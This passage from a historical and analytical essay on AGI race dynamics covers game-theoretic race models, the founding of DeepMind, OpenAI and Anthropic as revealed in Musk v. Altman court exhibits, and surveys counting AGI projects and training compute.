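With g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a constant rate of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety, the thresholds for that rate are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and a safe pace are both equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interested firms can keep to a safe pace without any law.

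Secrecy makes this restraint harder to maintain. If rivals see a firm's new model only when the firm deploys it, the firm can race in private and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. Between the two thresholds, a safe pace lasts only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore saw a use for outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, who can observe a company's work before deployment.

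This is the opposite of the 2013 finding for hostile teams, but the two results are compatible. Public information is dangerous when teams can only choose once and it tells them that they are level, but it helps when each firm can respond to a rival that speeds up. Even then, the firms need some confidence in each other's rationality. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, and found that every equilibrium ends in disaster if that confidence is too low.

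Sharing methods has a different effect from revealing progress. In the 2013 model, when teams have equal and public capabilities, none has a lead that would let it take more care over safety, so disaster is certain if they mind losing at all. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that labs slow down if they all publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead by working faster, whereas a team in the 2013 model can always get ahead by cutting corners. Gan's result supports Hibbard's old case for openness under ideal conditions, but real labs publish late and keep some research private, and their foreign rivals can read what they publish.

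### What safety costs and what winning is worth

In the 2013 model, teams lose one point of speed for each point of safety they add. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that developers would need some safety just to make their AI work in the real world. Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky something similar. Halving the loss of speed would have the same effect as doubling the range of capability, and for two hostile teams with public capabilities, it would reduce the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. If safety didn't slow teams down, they would all choose complete safety.

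The 2013 model also assumes a single winner, whose disaster harms everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues described a race with many rounds, in which developers who skip precautions move faster but may lose everything they have earned. Their rivals are unharmed, so the model fits failed products better than human extinction. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game, and its teams also share each round's income from the AI market in proportion to their speed.

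In a variation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's tests could also cause a disaster. Both states then took fewer precautions, because each state's own precautions did less to protect it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the prize may also be smaller than governments think. Whether states race depends largely on how bad losing is compared with a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When both states fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. When they fear it somewhat less, they may both pause if they trust each other. When they fear it less still, they race, especially if they are nearly level. In some cases the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

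Roussel and colleagues attribute the cases that involve trust or a lone racer partly to a new assumption that a disaster can be worse than losing. But the 2013 model can already represent this with a low value of e. If a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, e is 0.1, and the chance of disaster for two teams with public capabilities falls from 67% to about 10%. Neither model measures how much governments fear a disaster. Roussel and colleagues' evidence that this fear is growing includes open letters and opinion polls, which may not reflect what heads of government believe. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

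### Companies and common rules

The mathematics of a race model is the same whatever the players are called. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the 2013 model with firms in place of teams, and the players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which builds on Han's work, are companies. A race model can therefore show what follows if a certain number of rivals have certain aims and choices, but not who will build AGI.

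*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which adding firms increases the danger, because each firm then moves resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting their computing power could therefore increase the risk.

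The 2013 model has no regulator, as a reader noted in the forum discussion. Suppose a law requires two hostile teams with public capabilities to maintain a safety level of at least 0.5. The runner-up cannot go any lower, so the leader can maintain 0.5 plus its lead and still win. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the law reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 21%. But a runner-up outside the law's reach might drop all its precautions, and it would then beat any law-abiding leader that was less than 0.5 ahead. The effect of a law therefore depends on who the developers are.

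Gan modeled three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common rule, they would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan estimated that under a rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Gan adjusted the model to fit the 18 months and the 75%, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimated benefit of the rule therefore depends on that scenario being right.

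Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower pace, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model they slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The audits could reduce risk, but in Gan's model the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before by going faster.

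## Letters and court exhibits from the founding of the AI companies

The people who founded today's largest AI companies discussed their rivals by name in private emails that a lawsuit later made public. They worried most about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Several of the founders knew the arguments SIAI's supporters had made and also concluded that a careful group should build AGI before a careless one did. Unlike SIAI, they were able to find funding for the attempt.

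### DeepMind

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. SIAI's Canadian branch had already given Legg a $10,000 prize for his research on machine superintelligence. In the summer of 2010, he and Hassabis spoke at SIAI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and through the trip they met Peter Thiel, one of SIAI's main donors. Thiel's investment firm became one of DeepMind's first backers, and Tallinn and Musk also invested. SIAI had helped a competitor find funding while still hoping to assemble its own team to build AGI.

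In 2008 Legg told Yudkowsky that safety research needed a concrete design to study, which fitted the idea of a laboratory that both built AI and studied its dangers. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, so DeepMind's founders had heard the warnings.

DeepMind began as something close to the small, careful team in SIAI's plans, but Google soon bought it. News reports put the price of the January 2014 sale at between $400 million and $650 million. Google could offer DeepMind's researchers far more computing power than a start-up could afford. As a condition of the sale, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google never published a list of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it had any influence.

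In later interviews Hassabis said he hoped to slow development as AGI came near, so that outside scientists could study the system before anyone made it more powerful. Only a laboratory with a long lead could do that without being overtaken. The plan also required everyone else to trust the leading laboratory, and some of the richest people in California didn't trust it.

### "Someone other than Google"

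On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would try to recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up.

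A month later Altman sent details. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The project would start with seven to ten people, and five trustees, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what was good for the world when this was unclear. Musk agreed to all of it. Altman had borrowed the name of the Manhattan Project, a government program that employed more than a hundred thousand people. His starting team would be smaller than the couple of dozen people Yudkowsky had planned for in 2000.

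Altman expected a huge, easily identified company to build AGI, and laws can constrain that kind of developer most easily. In his first email, he promised to comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. He and Musk had also been preparing a public letter about regulation, which he now proposed to hold back until the new laboratory was under way. But he did not consider asking lawmakers to restrain Google instead of racing it, and he gave Musk no argument for thinking that AI could not be stopped. His fear of Google explains why he wanted a rival laboratory quickly, but not why he had given up on stopping everyone from building AI.

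The emails were also a pitch to Musk, a rich man who had given $10 million for AI safety research four months earlier, so Altman had good reason to choose arguments that Musk would like. Still, Google remained the stated reason when other people joined. The U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which summarises the undisputed facts, records that the founders concluded after months of discussion that someone other than Google should develop AGI. Musk later gave a more personal explanation. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI existed because Larry Page of Google had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life.

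The choice of rival affected practical decisions from the start. When Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk a draft of the public announcement in November 2015, Musk wanted a figure much larger than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually gave about $38 million. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the new staff and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

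Musk told his colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He thought DeepMind's chance of success would likely pass 10% within two or three years. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes later exhibits that show the same fear. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and worked for Musk, begged him to find a way to slow down DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, calling it the only clearly good action she could see. That December, Musk wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

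These messages are good evidence of what Musk and his circle feared, but not of what Hassabis wanted. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes him as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. People who expect one project to overtake the rest of the world have reason to fear its leader whatever the leader intends, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

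### Whether to publish

OpenAI promised at its launch to spread AI as widely as possible. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that many AIs in many hands could contain the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than everything else. He had in mind a rival that would win by keeping AGI to itself.

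Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander described a different rival in his reply, *Should AI Be Open?*, on Slate Star Codex. In it, Dr. Good tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral will win any fair race because he skips the testing, so Dr. Good needs nearly all the best researchers to join him. He loses that advantage if he publishes his designs, because Dr. Amoral can download them and run them on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.

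Alexander's argument depends on a fast takeoff and on AI being hard to control. He agreed that if AI improves slowly and does what people want, many roughly equal AIs will probably exist and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. He could think of no harm from a monopolist comparable to human extinction. If one company became too powerful, he argued, the government could break it up, as it had threatened to do to Microsoft. He thought this would fail only if an AI could outgrow the American military before officials noticed, and that handing out the plans in such a world would be madness. Unlike the founders, who feared a large company, Alexander trusted regulation to deal with one and was more afraid of a careless stranger.

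An acquaintance sent Musk the essay in January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to the other founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, mostly accepted the argument. He agreed that publishing everything could help "someone unscrupulous" who had an overwhelming amount of hardware, and said that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer. He wrote that "open" in the company's name meant that everybody should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied, "Yup".

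Sutskever sent his email three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Altman's promise to Levy had been much broader, but OpenAI did not keep its doubts entirely private. In March 2016 Brockman prepared an answer for *Wired* that said it might later be better not to share dangerous technology immediately. Sutskever also gave a motive for openness unrelated to rivals' power, which was that OpenAI needed researchers and researchers like to publish.

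Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017, distinguishes between several things a laboratory might share. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. Sharing source code and scientific results would mostly be beneficial at first, but it could bring the leading projects closer together just as they approached advanced AI. The leader might then be unable to take any precaution that caused a delay without losing the race. In the 2013 race model he helped write, a smaller lead also reduces safety. If two hostile teams know each other's capabilities and publication shrinks the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety level also falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

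Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, made a third argument. He told Musk in January 2018 that Google could immediately copy any published advance and run it on a much larger scale. If OpenAI could not seriously compete, continuing to publish might help Google "for free". Rivalry with Google had made openness attractive in 2015, but Karpathy recommended against it because he thought Google's strength was its computers, which publishing could not share with others.

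| Rival to worry about | Source of its strength | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A company that keeps AGI to itself (Altman) | Ideas nobody else has | Others catch up |
| A careless developer with a large computer (Alexander, Sutskever) | Speed, from skipping tests | It gets the design it lacked |
| Google (Karpathy) | More hardware than anyone | It uses the ideas on a larger scale |

Hibbard's old case for openness depended on another assumption, that democratic governments would outpace any malicious user of a published design. Openness can therefore be a safeguard or a disaster, depending on who else has a lot of computing power and how careful they are with it.

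### Ten billion dollars of hardware

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AGI yet because key ideas were missing, and that top people would produce them. He wrote that massive clusters of computers were well worth having, but "they play a less important role". This was close to SIAI's view that building AI mainly required new insights, and it suited a non-profit that planned to compete by hiring the best scientists.

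By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in emails that OpenAI (2024) published. He wrote in June that a large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments but could not run any single experiment much faster, so a university could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

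A second email, in July, had the subject line "The business of building AGI". Sutskever observed that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to remember what they were doing and to improve on it. A laboratory's hardware therefore limits what its staff can discover, however clever they are. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had about 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and said that spending would have to grow exponentially every year. But he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

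At its 2011 rate of spending, SIAI would have needed 20,000 years to pay such a bill, which is twice the price of the computer that Hibbard had expected wealthy organisations to own. The next year's share was much smaller. Sutskever estimated that the 5,000 processors would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million or $6 million to run, at a time when Musk was giving $5 million a quarter. Donations might have covered this first step, but they could not cover a bill that multiplied every year.

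The founders reconsidered the non-profit almost at once. On 13 July, the day after the second email, Brockman told Zilis that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later Musk sent them a news story about China's ambitions in AI, and Brockman replied with a three-stage path for OpenAI. It would be a research non-profit until the end of 2017, then a company that made AI and hardware, and finally a "government project", with question marks in place of a date. Brockman thus expected OpenAI to become whatever kind of developer could afford each stage.

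Yudkowsky turned to a private team after lowering his estimate of the cost. Sutskever, by contrast, raised his estimate, and within days the founders were discussing a company. In both cases people changed their estimate before they changed the organisation, and they explained the connection at the time. Sutskever's estimate was only an informed guess. In the same email he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

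Two facts weaken the case that the estimate caused the change. Musk had already suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit in November 2015, long before anyone mentioned ten billion dollars. Brockman also had a financial motive, which he recorded in private notes that the U.S. District Court quoted. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and in November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". OpenAI could have needed a great deal of capital even if nobody there had cared about money. But the founding plans of other organisations may also leave out personal motives like Brockman's, and nobody has read their founders' private notes out in court.

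### Who would hold the controls

Musk wanted a majority of the new company's shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Altman that the proposal gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered to him a great deal. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it would be foolish to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

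They questioned Altman too, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes after they sent the email. He told them to either leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

The founders' worry follows from the belief that the first AGI will be decisive. If AGI arrives in many places at about the same time, controlling one company only makes a person very rich. Yudkowsky also believed the first AGI would be decisive, but he had expected a Friendly AI to decide for itself how to use its position. Brockman and Sutskever assumed, as Hibbard had in 2003, that the AI would do what its owner wanted, so they argued about ownership. At the trial years later, Altman recalled that his co-founders had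 asked Musk what would happen to Musk's control when he died. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony that Musk said control should perhaps pass to his children.

For some months the founders looked for money elsewhere. They considered selling digital tokens to the public, but the idea worried members of the safety team and Musk refused to support it. Karpathy advised attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as "its cash cow", because he saw no other option that might reach Google's scale within a decade. Musk agreed and told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI itself. He replied that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018.

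### The Charter and the company

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and commits OpenAI to making sure that AGI benefits everyone. The company would try to build AGI itself because, it argued, "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" unless it also worked at the cutting edge. But it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed.

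In the best-known clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. OpenAI feared that developers might be competing too hard late in the race to take proper precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

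OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and help it instead suits a race between a few laboratories that know each other. OpenAI could not help a programmer it had never heard of, and nobody could check how close such a person was to success. Among known laboratories, the promise would remove a competitor at the most dangerous moment, which in the 2013 model lengthens the winner's average lead. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to qualify. Its founders had started OpenAI because they distrusted the most likely candidate, and a developer that distrusts everyone ahead of it would never have to keep such a promise.

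In the Charter, OpenAI also anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources", and in March 2019 it announced a company, OpenAI LP, to raise them. It said it expected to need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that limit would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board would control the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and they could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

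Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. According to the U.S. District Court, Microsoft also received the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release the model as open source. OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all the intellectual property it had developed out of the non-profit. In 2018, Microsoft's technology chief had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of the plans, as he could not imagine they had meant to fund a closed, profit-making business.

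In four years, OpenAI's founders had acquired a corporate partner as large as Google, the rival they had set out to beat. They competed with Google because they feared it, and competing required money on Google's scale. The limits on profit and the board's control were attempts to accept that money without taking on an ordinary company's motives.

### A grant and a board seat

Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI from inside. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Other donors had already pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The board seat would let it help shape how a likely builder of AGI approached safety.

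Five years earlier, Karnofsky had complained that SIAI spent too little time with the people most likely to build AGI. The grant put him on a board with some of them. This kind of outreach makes sense only if an organisation with a board will build AGI and advocates can guess which one. Open Philanthropy also had unusually close ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that Amodei, who by then worked at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

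The emails from that September offer limited evidence of how much influence the grant had bought. Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the idea of a for-profit company and might give a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed. This account is third-hand, and Karnofsky may have changed his view later. But OpenAI created the for-profit company in 2019 while he was still on the board, and $100 million would have bought only a hundredth of Sutskever's ten billion dollars of hardware.

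### Anthropic and the extra racer

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn, who had backed both SIAI and DeepMind, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. No court has published the Anthropic founders' emails, so the reasons below come from public statements by a company that had to attract staff, investors and customers.

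Anthropic's first argument is that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so studying them requires such models, which cost too much to train without a company's income. Its second is that a careful company at the frontier can develop safety practices that customers come to expect and competitors copy, and will have more influence over lawmakers than an outsider. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. Both arguments assume, as Altman did in his email of May 2015, that powerful AI is coming anyway. If so, Anthropic argues, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

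Critics object that each new lab founded out of caution adds another competitor. Hassabis and Legg, worried about AGI, founded DeepMind. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they worried about DeepMind, and the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they worried about OpenAI. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. These labs all compete for scientists and chips. OpenAI's launch began with a bidding war for staff, and Musk testified that hiring Sutskever away from Google had ended his friendship with Larry Page.

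Anthropic's supporters answer that the race would continue without it, so one more company changes the pace only a little but could change the outcome a lot if it is careful and wins. The 2013 race model allows a rough comparison of the two effects. When hostile teams know each other's capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. Suppose, as the model does not, that the third team is so careful that its AGI would certainly be safe. The total risk is then 75% multiplied by the chance that another team wins, which is below 67% if the careful team has more than one chance in nine of winning. If the careful team's AGI would still cause a disaster half the time, the team needs more than one chance in three.

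Entry is therefore easiest to defend for a company that is both much more careful than its rivals and likely to win, but those two qualities conflict. Anthropic finished training the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it then, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic was selling a product by the following March. The arithmetic also leaves out anything careful companies do to bring AGI closer, which counts against them, or to slow others down. People may listen when a company at the frontier proposes a slower pace, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

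The entrants' case depends heavily on the claim that nobody can stop AGI. If that is true, the only question is who builds it. But if only a few visible companies can build AGI, governments might be able to stop them, and each new company makes that harder. Altman's email treated the claim as settled at a time when he could have named nearly all the serious competitors.

### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, accusing them of breaking the promises that had persuaded him to donate. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a business, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and award more than $130 billion to the non-profit. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a company himself and had left when he couldn't control it. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the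 case should go to trial, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). The jury did not rule on whether the founders had betrayed OpenAI's original purpose. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

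The exhibits matter more than the verdict for a history of strategy because the writers gave their reasons before they knew how things would turn out. Sutskever did not know in 2017 that large models would succeed, and in December 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Musk put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant beside Google at 0%. People tend to leave out such forecasts when they recall their reasoning later. The emails also contain statements that the writers probably would not have chosen to publish, such as Sutskever's remark about openness and recruitment.

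Lawyers chose which letters the public would see. The U.S. District Court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required them to publish each exhibit on the day the court admitted it, but they had no reason to offer anything that didn't help their side. OpenAI arranged its own selection under headings that support its case, including the claim that Musk "demanded majority equity, absolute control, and to be CEO". Musk's lawyers relied on Brockman's notes. Each side exposed things the other would have hidden, so the collection is less one-sided than either party's version. But because the two sides were fighting over promises, shares and control, the exhibits mostly cover those subjects and rarely mention the founders' technical ideas about safety, though the founders may still have had some.

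The founders did not put all of their plans in writing. When Zilis urged Musk in 2018 to slow Hassabis down, Musk doubted he could do so in any meaningful way and suggested they talk about it by phone that night.

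## What counts of projects and records of cost show

Sutskever's ten billion dollars and the couple of million that Yudkowsky had once set aside to rent a supercomputer were both guesses. Meanwhile, other people polled researchers, counted the projects whose stated aim was to build AGI, and recorded how much computing went into each new model. Such data can show whether an assumption about who would build AGI was correct, but they are weaker evidence that the assumption shaped a strategy, unless people changed their plans after seeing the numbers.

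### Polls in 2009 and 2011

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference for AGI specialists in Washington, DC. They published the highlights in a magazine (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010) and the results in a journal (*How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011). Eleven respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Eight worked for independent research groups, information technology organisations or major corporations, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney.

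The respondents estimated the chance that the outcome would be bad for humanity when an AI first passed the Turing test (held a conversation well enough to seem human). They gave separate estimates for an AI built by an open-source project, the US military and a company seeking profit. Only four people gave the same figure for all three, so most thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Four put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the AI. Some shared Yudkowsky's fear of the AI itself, and others shared Hibbard's fear of the people who would control it. The questions did not cover a small private team like the one SIAI hoped to assemble.

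Another question was how much sooner AGI would arrive if research received $100 billion a year. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, most respondents changed their predictions by only a few years, though a typing error meant that some of them had read $1 billion. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by "just a few dedicated, capable researchers", much as SIAI did. Several thought so much money would slow the field, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration.

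Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere because the respondents stood to gain the most from extra funding. But many respondents feared that the money would go to the wrong work, and several warned against a crash programme that followed a single approach. Researchers with their own approaches could easily have lost out to such a programme, so expressing doubts may have been in their interest.

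Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked more directly who would build human-level AI first. They polled people at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in January 2011, and 35 (about 41%) replied. Respondents gave the highest probabilities to industry, academia and the military or government, with no statistically significant difference between the three. They generally thought small independent groups and open-source projects were less likely to be first. Answers did not differ significantly between philosophers, computer scientists and business people.

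Sandberg and Bostrom warned that this was an informal poll of a self-selected group. Still, it took place a month before SIAI's staff told Karnofsky about their hopes for a future team, and it suggests that people interested in the subject already expected a large organisation to win. SIAI could have agreed with them and still tried to win the race, because a group that believes the first AGI will decide everyone's future may want to enter even with a small chance of winning. The strategy therefore required only a belief that a small team could succeed, even if it was unlikely to.

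Respondents who gave open-source projects a better chance also tended to expect an extremely good outcome (correlation 0.64). They may have been hopeful because they expected open-source AI, or expected open-source AI because they liked that kind of project. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right, and much of the evidence from the founding plans has the same problem.

### Counting the projects

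*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project, and it found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), a follow-up for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found 72. A project qualified if it said it was working on AGI or did research aimed at building AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also needed some public sign of activity, such as a paper or a website update, within the past three years.

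Most of the increase came from better searching. The 2020 survey added searches of Crunchbase, which lists companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, including 25 that Baum had missed. All but one of the missed projects had no more than about 15 full-time staff, and the other had no more than about 30. Baum had found all the larger projects that the 2020 survey identified as active in 2017. This supports one part of the lone-genius scenario, that small teams are hard to find even when they have websites and are not trying to hide.

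Six of the 70 projects could not have been found in 2017 because they had no public presence then and only became public later. Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about as many were hidden in 2020. Their method can detect a secret project only after it becomes public, so it cannot estimate how many projects stay secret.

The table below shows where the projects were based. Three of the projects active in 2017 and four of those active in 2020 appear in two rows.

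| Type of institution | Active in 2017 (revised count) | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | 32 | 39 |
| University | 21 | 15 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 |
| Non-profit | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 7 |

The typical AGI project in 2020 was a small team. Thirty projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 had between about five and 15. The smallest appeared to be one person's hobby. Only four had more than about 50 people: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest were over 100 times the size of the smallest.

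These differences matter for the 2013 race model, which assumes that capabilities are evenly spread. With 72 hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, the model gives a 99% chance of disaster. But if staff numbers are even a rough guide to capability, most of the 72 were never close to the lead, and the race involved only a handful. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that size could be misleading. Of the four largest projects, only the two outside Lausanne went on to lead the field.

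The rules for inclusion also left out much of the work that mattered most. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey one by one and they would have swamped the results. Google Brain was left out because it concentrated on narrower kinds of AI. The surveys therefore counted the groups that claimed to be building AGI, which were not necessarily those making the most progress towards it.

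The 2020 survey also gives a rough test of whether outreach to researchers worked. Five years after the Puerto Rico conference, 18 of the 72 projects had dedicated safety work and 12 more acknowledged that AGI raised safety issues. Four dismissed the concerns, and Fitzgerald and colleagues could find no position for the other 38. Among purely corporate projects, 19 of 42 did safety work or acknowledged the issues, compared with 5 of 13 purely academic ones. In 2017, Baum had also found companies more active on safety than universities. These findings may be only weak evidence against critics who expected profit to make developers careless, since a company can easily put a sentence about safety on its website.

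Governments were almost absent from the survey. Nine projects had military connections, mostly funding for basic research, and no large project belonged to a government. Tomasik had expected governments to build AGI first, and respondents to the 2011 poll thought the military was about as likely to do so as industry. The survey would have missed any classified programme, but Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from the public record that governments were more likely to regulate AGI developers than to develop AGI themselves.

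### Computing and money

*AI and Compute*, a short 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, estimated that the number of operations used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, it would have grown only about sevenfold. Most of the increase therefore came from developers using more chips at once rather than from better chips.

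Growth has since slowed but remains fast. OpenAI's figure implies that computing grew more than 11-fold a year. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, puts the rate for leading language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, or about a 10,000-fold increase in under six years.

Developers accepted this expense largely because they could predict how much it would improve their models. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's error in predicting the next piece of text. The error fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing. When all three grow together, the error is roughly proportional to the amount of computing to the power of −0.05, so ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11% and a hundred times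 by about 21%. The exact shape of the network mattered much less than its size.

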